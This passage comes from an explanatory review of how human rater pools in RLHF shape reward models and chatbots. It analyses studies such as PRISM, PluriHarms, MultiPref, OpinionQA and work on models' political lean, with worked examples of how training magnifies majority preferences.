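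This kind of wavering does limited harm to a reward model, because an 80–20 split still gives a sensible score gap of 1.39. The harm is greater if raters have no preference, or if their choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt.

### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have put great effort into combining ratings and very little into checking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They accept that people probably have stable views when one answer is clearly better, but worry mostly about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. They looked for instability in two public datasets.

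In PRISM, a dataset built to study differences between groups, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts in which the same person had scored both answers, and found 136 with scores at least 15 points apart. Many of these pairs had different answers, which is a good reason to give different scores. But 65 had the same prompt and the same answer, and in 44 of those the chatbot was also the same. The scores in these 44 pairs were 35 points apart on average.

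One person wrote "Hello", received a friendly offer of help, and scored this same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find). Ghafouri and colleagues called 25 of the 44 cases non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one.

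They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. In four cases, the rater had apparently misread the answer or the task. In one of these, a chatbot merely repeated the prompt and received scores of 47 and 1. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

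This is weaker evidence than the examples suggest. The 44 pairs were chosen because their scores were far apart, so they cannot show how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for the contradictions are also a matter of interpretation. They report that all 18 cases with greetings and other small talk were non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to decide what was a non-attitude, so a strong link between the two is not surprising.

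Some of the scores may have a more ordinary explanation. People in PRISM saw answers from several chatbots, and a rater might give a plain greeting 100 beside a strange one and 50 beside a warmer one. Those scores would reflect a preference, but only relative to the other answers. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because they record which answer the rater preferred, not a number on a scale.

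In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone rated both versions, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 7.9% of 392 cases, raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

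Of the people who rated two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% gave them scores more than 30 points apart. These differences mostly cancelled out, as noise should, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. Two requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor had a similar share of large differences (24%), including one person who gave them 100 and 0, but their averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The milder-sounding version mentioned maximising power output and lacked the phrase "ignoring alarms". Many raters seem to have been influenced in the same direction, so adding more raters would not remove the difference.

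It is a mistake only if the two requests are equivalent. A single researcher made that judgment for all seven pairs, and a rater could reasonably think that someone who wants to ignore alarms is more dangerous. With so few pairs, one debatable judgment noticeably changes the result.

### Would removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that leaving out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To find these raters, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rated prompts on that theme alike. Most people had ratios below 1, so they rated prompts on the same theme more alike than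 chance would predict. The half with lower ratios also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and across all raters the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

This ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score twice. A rater who gives 10 to a question about avoiding an overdose and 95 to one about selling drugs to children will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives every question about drugs 100, though the first may have read the prompts more carefully. Strict raters who treat a whole theme as harmful will tend to look consistent, which could explain much of the link between consistency and high ratings. A developer who dropped the "inconsistent" half to reduce noise might instead be removing the more lenient raters.

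Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they got 18.6% from the counts in their appendix. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting any rating above the midpoint as harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts. All 28 changes together would be 18.6% of about 150, but then the figure would also include changes from removing the consistent raters. They also don't report a comparison with two halves chosen at random, which would show how many labels change simply because a different five people voted.

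Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistent ratings, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire. But they didn't train a chatbot or reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. Their evidence shows that unstable ratings exist in real datasets, but it is too thin to establish how common they are or how much they matter.

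### Checking raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking each rater's consistency by showing them 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. The rater's score is the share of repeated comparisons on which they make the same choice both times. For a choice between two answers, a score near 50% suggests guessing. The repeats would not cost much. In their example, a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each costs $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250.

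The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeated questions per rater. Twenty are enough to catch someone who clicks at random, since that person has only a 0.6% chance of matching 16 or more of their earlier choices. But twenty are too few to rank careful raters, because someone who would match 80% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100%.

A developer can also reword a prompt without changing its meaning, or swap the positions of the two answers, and see whether the rater's choice changes. None of these checks would reveal a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can have perfect test-retest consistency and still disagree with each other. Someone has to ask them what they think the word means to discover the difference.

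### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's choices may also vary with their mood or energy. This noise averages out if one person is tired on Monday and another on Thursday. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that it doesn't average out when many raters work under the same strain. They suggest that people who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. These raters would agree with one another, so measuring inter-rater agreement would not reveal the problem.

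Their calculation shows how a modest effect could grow. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a more practical one, but 20% of the comparisons come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. The overall vote moves from 50–50 to 53–47, which produces a gap of only 0.12 in reward-model score. But with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3.

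All of these numbers are assumptions. There is evidence of psychological harm among content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little about people who compare chatbot answers. They also present no ratings that show the effect. Exhausted people may well judge differently, but it isn't obvious that they would all prefer comforting answers. Some might just choose the shorter answer to finish sooner.

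If strain affects raters' choices, those choices should drift during a long session, and more so after a run of distressing prompts, even when the subject, the chatbot version and the guidelines stay the same. Outsiders can look for traces of this drift in a finished chatbot's answers, but testing for it directly requires records of what each rater saw and when, which the companies do not publish.

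## Do different groups of raters choose different answers?

Before training anything, a developer can have two groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers to check whether the choice of raters matters. Few public datasets allow this comparison. Jha (2026) tried four in *Whose Gold?* and could use only two. In PRISM, each conversation had a single participant, so no two people rated the same answers. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which rating.

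### Experts and crowd raters

The larger of the two usable datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six chatbots. Two crowd raters (ordinary online workers) and two screened experts judged each pair of answers on a five-point scale. The two raters in a group often disagreed, which left no majority. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, even though the dataset's creators had assumed that raters of the same type would not vary. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters.

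The experts and the crowd reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner. Jha found something similar in MT-Bench, a dataset rated by its own authors and by experts they recruited. On 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups reached different verdicts 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

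Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum for MultiPref because raters are more likely to be unanimous on easy pairs. But the true figure could be lower, since the share of all 10,461 pairs with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties within a pool.

Noise alone could also produce a figure like 9.2%, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from a real difference between experts and crowd raters. Suppose every rater, expert or crowd, has an 80% chance of picking the better answer, and there are no ties. Two raters will both pick the better answer 64% of the time and both pick the worse one 4% of the time. If two such pairs of raters are each unanimous, they will pick opposite winners in about 11% of cases (2 × 0.64 × 0.04, divided by 0.68²). Comparing two separate sets of crowd raters would show how much disagreement to expect within one pool, but MultiPref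 has too few raters per pair of answers for that.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these disagreements, experts and crowd raters ranked MultiPref's six chatbots in the same order. MT-Bench's two pools of raters also agreed on the order of its six chatbots. Rankings can match in this way because they depend on each chatbot's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. If experts and the crowd disagree on whether a chatbot won 98 comparisons, with experts giving it 50 of those wins and the crowd giving it the other 48, its two win totals differ by only two.

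In MultiPref, the chatbots' win rates among crowd raters ranged from 2.1 percentage points lower to 2.8 points higher than among experts, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each chatbot appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, so by a rough calculation, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point if all the judgements were independent. This suggests that the two groups have slightly different tastes, though a few raters with strong habits who each judged many comparisons could also explain the result.

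Two neighbours in the ranking swap places only if the lower one's win rate gains on the higher one's by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two chatbots' shifts in win rate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. From top to bottom, the gaps between neighbours in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two chatbots 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, so the ranking stayed the same partly by luck.

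A longer ranking would probably change. If ten chatbots were evenly spaced over the same range, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair would have a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be about 86%, and with twenty chatbots it would be over 99.9%.

Jha's check on this calculation is weaker than it looks. The formula predicts a 28% chance of some change in the order of six evenly spaced chatbots, and when Jha repeatedly resampled the real comparisons, the order also changed 28% of the time. But the six real chatbots aren't evenly spaced, and by the same formula their closest pair alone should swap 38% of the time, so the match seems to be a coincidence. The 86% is therefore a rough estimate, although a ranking surely changes more easily when the chatbots are closer together.

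*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents HUMAINE, a larger chatbot ranking that also shows differences between groups. It records raters' age, ethnicity and politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better with older people. HUMAINE's leaderboard contains 174,000 votes on 33 chatbots, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). With so many chatbots, some shifts of a place or two are probably due to chance, but the larger effect of age is interesting because developers worry more often about country and politics.

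InstructGPT's test with new, similarly recruited raters also fits this pattern. It is evidence that a model trained on 40 people's ratings can please people outside that group, but InstructGPT's answers were so much better than GPT-3's that a moderate difference in taste could hardly have reversed the result.

Jha suspects that opposite verdicts harm a reward model more than they harm a ranking, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this. The argument is only partly convincing, because a reward model also generalizes across similar prompts, so random disagreements between two pools of raters would largely cancel out, as they do in a ranking. A consistent difference would still affect the model. If experts regularly preferred shorter answers, for instance, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score short answers higher.

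Jha also had three language models judge a sample of MultiPref's pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on pairs where the model gave the same verdict after Jha swapped the order of the answers. Across all pairs, the measure Jha had chosen in advance, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three margins of error extended to zero. The models may have learned crowd preferences from crowd ratings in their training data, but Jha had no records of that training to check. When a developer reports how often an AI judge agrees with people, the figure may depend a little on which people they asked.

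### Raters from 75 countries

PRISM has a much more varied pool of raters than MultiPref. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They included samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched the census in age, ethnicity and gender. But everyone spoke English, and the full pool was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

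In late 2023, the researchers asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant scored their answers. The researchers told the chatbots to write no more than 50 words, so that length wouldn't decide the scores. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted to learn what participants themselves thought.

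Participants' backgrounds affected which questions they asked. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between background and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. So if raters write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic in 2022, a different group of raters will produce a dataset about different topics.

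People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people still preferred different answers when the question was the same.

The ranking of chatbots varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa. Some of this variation is surely noise, because the order of the top ten chatbots was unstable even when the researchers drew 100 participants at random, without regard to region. The ranking also varied by type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not on topics the participant chose freely, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

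This may be partly because participants disliked refusals and, to a lesser extent, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Both lower a cautious chatbot's scores more when people ask about abortion than when they ask for a recipe. But together with formatting, they explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### When a small group chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues used the American sample to test who gains and loses when the raters change. They drew a small group of participants, found the chatbot the group scored highest on average, and checked how a wider population had scored it. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative sample, and with groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

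Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that the population liked less. This is the effect of noise, since ten people's favourite depends heavily on which ten people are asked. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100 did, because of a bias that adding more men would not have fixed.

The choices of groups of 100 white people seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than those of representative groups of 100, but suited non-white participants worse. This may be because white people are a majority of the sample, so the choices of an all-white group reflect the majority's taste with less noise. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction could therefore conclude that leaving minorities out had improved the product.

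No chatbot was most people's first choice. Even the most popular one in the American sample came first only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others, compared with 25% by chance. Changing the raters would therefore change who is disappointed, but any single choice would disappoint many people. The experiment is limited because the groups chose between finished chatbots, and training a chatbot on a group's ratings could have larger or smaller effects.

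### What people ask for in their own words

Before talking to any chatbots, PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of participants, followed by kindness and support (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

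People who wanted the truth sometimes meant different things by it. Some asked for cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted facts they thought political correctness suppressed. Two raters who value truthfulness could therefore choose different answers to a question about immigration.

People disagreed on some values. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 162 who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, some of them calling the restrictions censorship. A reward model trained on pooled ratings from both sides will tend to favour the larger side's preferences.

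Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for kindness and support. People with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Latin America were 13 points less likely. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many traits without making predictions first. Their two coders also agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed, and people who didn't mention truthfulness may take it for granted.

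These results come from the same 1,500 people as PRISM's other findings, so they support those findings less than an independent survey would. They also date from 2023, and people who now use chatbots every day might have different complaints.

### Ratings of safety and offensiveness

Many companies also ask raters whether an answer is harmful or offensive, and a person's background could matter more for these judgments. *DICES Dataset* (2023) has many people rate the safety of each chatbot conversation, records their ethnicity, age and gender, and keeps all their votes instead of a single verdict. This lets researchers compare how different groups judged the same conversation, which isn't possible with PRISM.

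Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 262 people to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample matched the American population in sex, age and race. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.3 points higher than people under 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

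Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed these ratings and found much weaker evidence for the group differences. The 262 people had each made about 50 ratings, for a total of 13,036. The original analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for both, none of the differences between groups remained significant.

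The estimates barely changed. Black participants still scored comments nearly 0.2 points higher than Asian participants did, but the margin of error grew from about 0.09 points to 0.31. The groups may well differ, but 262 people are too few to tell, and collecting more ratings from the same people would hardly help.

This is the same problem as estimating users' preferences from 40 raters. The margins of error grew by a factor of about 3.6, which by the Kish formula implies that ρ was about 0.24. This means about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the same comment came from lasting differences between raters. That is well above the 0.05 assumed earlier for comparisons of chatbot answers, but the two figures measure different things. A rater's strictness matters less in a comparison, because adding a point to every score doesn't change which of two comments the rater scores higher.

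Pei and Jurgens also tested reading comprehension by asking people to find the answers to questions in a passage. Participants with graduate degrees scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than those who had only finished high school. This analysis had the same weakness, since each person answered ten questions. Still, it isn't surprising that education would help with this task, and developers who want accurate ratings have good reason to consider raters' education.

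### How much a rater's background explains

Several studies find that knowing someone's background helps little in predicting their ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten sets of ratings of toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. Traits such as age, gender and education, along with attitudes and habits in some cases, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The figure was 2.9% for Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness ratings and 1.4% for their politeness ratings.

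By comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Differences between the texts explained far more of the variance in ratings than the raters' traits did. Texts and traits together still left roughly 25% to 70% of the variance unexplained. Some of the rest may reflect experiences and beliefs that nobody asked about, and some is inconsistency within each rater.

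Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and other visible traits explained only a limited part of the variation. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether details such as people's age and gender helped a model predict their ratings. Maurer and colleagues list the paper among the studies that found no convincing benefit. Its title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

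These findings are a good reason not to treat one rater as representative of a group. If a pool has one woman over 65 from Kenya, her ratings mostly reflect her own taste. But the mix of raters can still matter, because a trait that explains very little about individual ratings can still decide which answer wins a vote.

Suppose users belong to two equally large groups and split 50–50 over two answers, and that group membership explains 3% of the variance in their choices. If 1 means choosing answer A and 0 means choosing B, the variance is 0.25. Three percent of that is 0.0075, and its square root is about 0.087, so each group is about 8.7 percentage points from the overall average. One group therefore favours A by about 59–41, and the other favours B by the same margin. Knowing someone's group would let you guess their choice correctly only about 59% of the time, but the majority choice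 in a large pool drawn from a single group would depend on which group it was.

If users favour A by 90–10, the same 3% has much less effect. The two groups would then favour A by about 95–5 and 85–15, and any reasonably large pool of raters would prefer A. A reward model would still give A a larger lead if trained on the first group's ratings (about 2.9) than on the second's (about 1.7).

### The prompts where the pool matters

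The pool of raters therefore matters most when people are nearly evenly divided on a prompt and their opinions are related to who they are. Before they used the chatbots, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. The importance of a chatbot sharing their values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. If someone asks for a clear explanation of compound interest, raters from Lagos and Leeds will probably want much the same thing. They are more likely to disagree if the question is about abortion, or if one answer is chatty and the other formal.

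But a prompt's general subject may be too broad a guide to where groups differ. Maurer and colleagues looked at four collections of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive language and found that differences between groups often appeared only for certain texts. In Pei and Jurgens' data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another dataset, women seemed to react more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution. In a third, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so averaging over politics would hide that effect of age.

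Many of these patterns did not carry over from one dataset to another. Even when Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters of a single dataset into two halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. How much a rater cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm was one factor that had an effect in both halves. For judgements of harm, a developer might therefore learn more by asking raters about their moral views than by balancing age and gender alone, although asking about every attitude would be impractical.

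In Jha's results, experts and crowd raters disagreed slightly more often when one chatbot was clearly better overall (about 51% of the time for the most uneven matches) than when the two were about equally good (about 48% for the closest ones). These figures cover all of MultiPref and include the effect of tie-breaking. A better chatbot can still give a worse answer to a particular question, so a developer can't assume that which group of raters it uses only matters when comparing two similar models.

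For specialist questions of fact, the important difference between raters is what they know. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of PRISM's conversations and found 12 chatbot answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Another participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Even a pool of raters that matched the census exactly would contain very few people who know a specialist subject well enough to do that.

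## Do the raters' views end up in the chatbot?

When raters disagree about which answer is better, RLHF doesn't usually produce a chatbot that gives each answer as often as raters chose it. Suppose raters compare two ways of answering the same question, A and B. For 60% of them, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. B has the higher average value, 0.94 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) compared with 0.60 for A. But a comparison doesn't record how strongly raters prefer an answer, so A wins 60–40, and its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

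Training then magnifies the majority's preference, as it did with the earlier 75–25 vote. If the starting version gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A become exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot gives A about 98% of the time, so the people who strongly prefer B almost never get it. A stronger KL penalty would keep the chatbot closer to the 60–40 vote, but it would also preserve more of the answers that nearly everyone dislikes.

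The example assumes that all raters do the same amount of work and vote for the answer they value more, that the reward model reproduces their vote exactly, and that training reaches its mathematical optimum. The averages also assume that we can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which is debatable. Careless raters would bring the vote closer to even, but training with β = 0.1 would still turn a 55–45 vote into an 88–12 split.

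This makes the mix of raters more important than it appears from their votes. In the earlier example, two groups split 59–41 in opposite directions. At β = 0.1, a chatbot trained on the first group's ratings would give A about 97% of the time, and one trained on the second group's ratings would give B just as often.

### How a reward model combines conflicting votes

Most prompts have more than two possible answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to a mixed pool's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other answers:

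BC(a) = average, over the other answers b, of the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b

During fitting, if the model predicts too low an average vote share for an answer, raising that answer's score slightly reduces the penalty. The penalty is therefore smallest when every answer's predicted average share equals its real one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the answer with the highest real share gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

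Adding a third answer, C, can change the winner. Suppose everyone prefers B to C, and the 40% who dislike A prefer C to A. A beats both B and C by 60–40, so its average share is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. B now scores about 0.3 higher than A, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot gives B about 21 times as often as A. Under Borda count, an answer that beats every other answer head-to-head can still lose, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failure of the method.

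The change is arguably an improvement here, because B has the higher average value. But it happened only because the developer showed raters an answer that was nobody's favourite. Real reward models also generalize from similar prompts and answers, so adding one answer would rarely have such a simple effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the ranking matches average value if raters' differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as they roughly would if the differences were just noise. The two can differ when an answer matters much more to a minority than to everyone else. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the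 students who need the money.

No method of fitting a reward model can always avoid this, because the same comparisons can result from different strengths of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't claim that average value is always a better guide.

### Whose opinions did early models match?

The best-known evidence from trained models is now mainly of historical interest. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, on subjects from guns to privacy. For each question, the study compared the probability the model gave to each option with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. The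 dataset is called OpinionQA.

Their measure of similarity for one question is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the average distance, in steps along the scale of options, that one would have to move one set of answers to turn it into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI's models that had only been through pre-training were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. After feedback training, its models were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The scores of two OpenAI models, averaged over all the questions, show the change:

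| Group | davinci (pre-training only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback training) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The match became worse for every group in the table, though it fell less for liberals than for conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues traced this to the newer model's certainty, since it typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which is higher than among liberals themselves. If 70% of liberals choose one of two options and a model chooses it 99% of the time, the similarity is only 0.71, even though the model gives the liberal majority's answer. We'd expect this if training magnified the majority's view, but other parts of training can also make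 a model more certain.

The measure also gives higher scores to models that spread their answers widely. OpenAI's small model ada scored higher than the much larger davinci with every political and income group, though ada seems unlikely to have modelled American opinion better. So a model without feedback training may match poorer or more moderate people partly because those groups' answers are more evenly spread.

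The raters' opinions may not explain the liberal shift. The known InstructGPT raters were mostly young and highly educated, which is consistent with that explanation, but most weren't American, so it isn't clear why their ratings would move a model towards the views of wealthy American liberals in particular. Santurkar and colleagues cautioned against inferring the make-up of the pool from the model's opinions, because OpenAI hadn't published the data or details of the raters behind its commercial models.

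Other details don't fit a simple explanation based on raters. AI21's model trained with feedback still resembled models trained without it. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. People aged 65 and over were missing from the InstructGPT survey, and the models matched their views poorly, but so did the models that had never learned from ratings.

### The political lean of newer models

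Studies of newer models still tend to find that they lean left. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) gave several models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. All of them scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned this way most strongly in English. In Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, some models gave more centrist or right-leaning answers. Larger models also tended to lean further left.

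The difference between languages doesn't rule out raters as a source of the model's politics. We might expect a model that had simply absorbed one pool's politics to express them in every language, but training on mostly English ratings could also affect English answers more.

On foreign policy, a chatbot's lean seems to depend on where its developer is based. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven finished chatbots with versions of the same models that had only been pre-trained. They described conflicts between two countries to the models, such as a military plane shot down in another country's airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order, and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that they wouldn't mistake a preference for the first option for a preference for a country.

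The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before post-training (all the training after pre-training), it was roughly neutral towards China. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 (2.91 on a logarithmic scale). In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from the developer's country. Western models became less favourable to China, and most Chinese ones became more favourable.

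Six out of seven is weak evidence by itself, since it would happen fairly often by chance. A test that also included the size of the changes gave a p-value of 0.032. But most of the Chinese models ended up close to neutral, so much of the effect comes from Qwen. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pre-trained models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't reveal.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't separate the raters' influence from the rest of Alibaba's post-training. Qwen could have come to favour China through the company's example answers, its rules about sensitive subjects or its raters' opinions. All the models were small (about 7 to 9 billion parameters). All three studies also appeared before the leading chatbots of autumn 2026, which may lean differently.

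### Could the training text explain the lean?

A chatbot may pick up a political leaning from its training text before anyone rates its answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models and used other language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the pre-training text. The sorting was imperfect, but in tests it missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so it probably didn't create the imbalance.

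They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions closely followed the balance of opinion in their training text, with a correlation of 0.88. Most models already showed this pattern before post-training, when they had not yet received any ratings, so ratings can't easily explain it. However, eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that the training text caused the positions.

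This can be consistent with OpinionQA, where models without feedback training were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, because the two studies measure different things. A model that agrees with free childcare 60% of the time leans left, but it may still match moderates better than liberals if 90% of liberals agree.

Ceron and colleagues found even larger imbalances in the post-training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in its example answers and by 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), nobody judged half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. Each of those pairs set an answer from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, against one from a much smaller model and counted the strong model's answer as better. The 4.5 to 1 ratio therefore shouldn't be read as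 a measure of the raters' politics.

OLMo 3's developer released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so bias can be measured at each stage. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four copies of the 7-billion-parameter version for biases that were not specifically political. The paper's measure of bias was about 18% after pre-training and 36% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example answers. It rose further with DPO, but also in the last stage, where OLMo 3 learned from verifiable rewards (automatic checks of its answers, without raters).

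*How Language Models Learn Taste* found a different pattern for brands. Three open models became more likely to recommend particular brands during preference training. The two OLMo models among them didn't move clearly towards the brands recommended by Qwen 3 32B, a stronger model, so they weren't just copying its recommendations. Preference training can evidently change what a model favours even on subjects where the data contains few real human opinions, so raters may not be responsible for every change that appears at this stage.

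### Reward models and the developer's instructions

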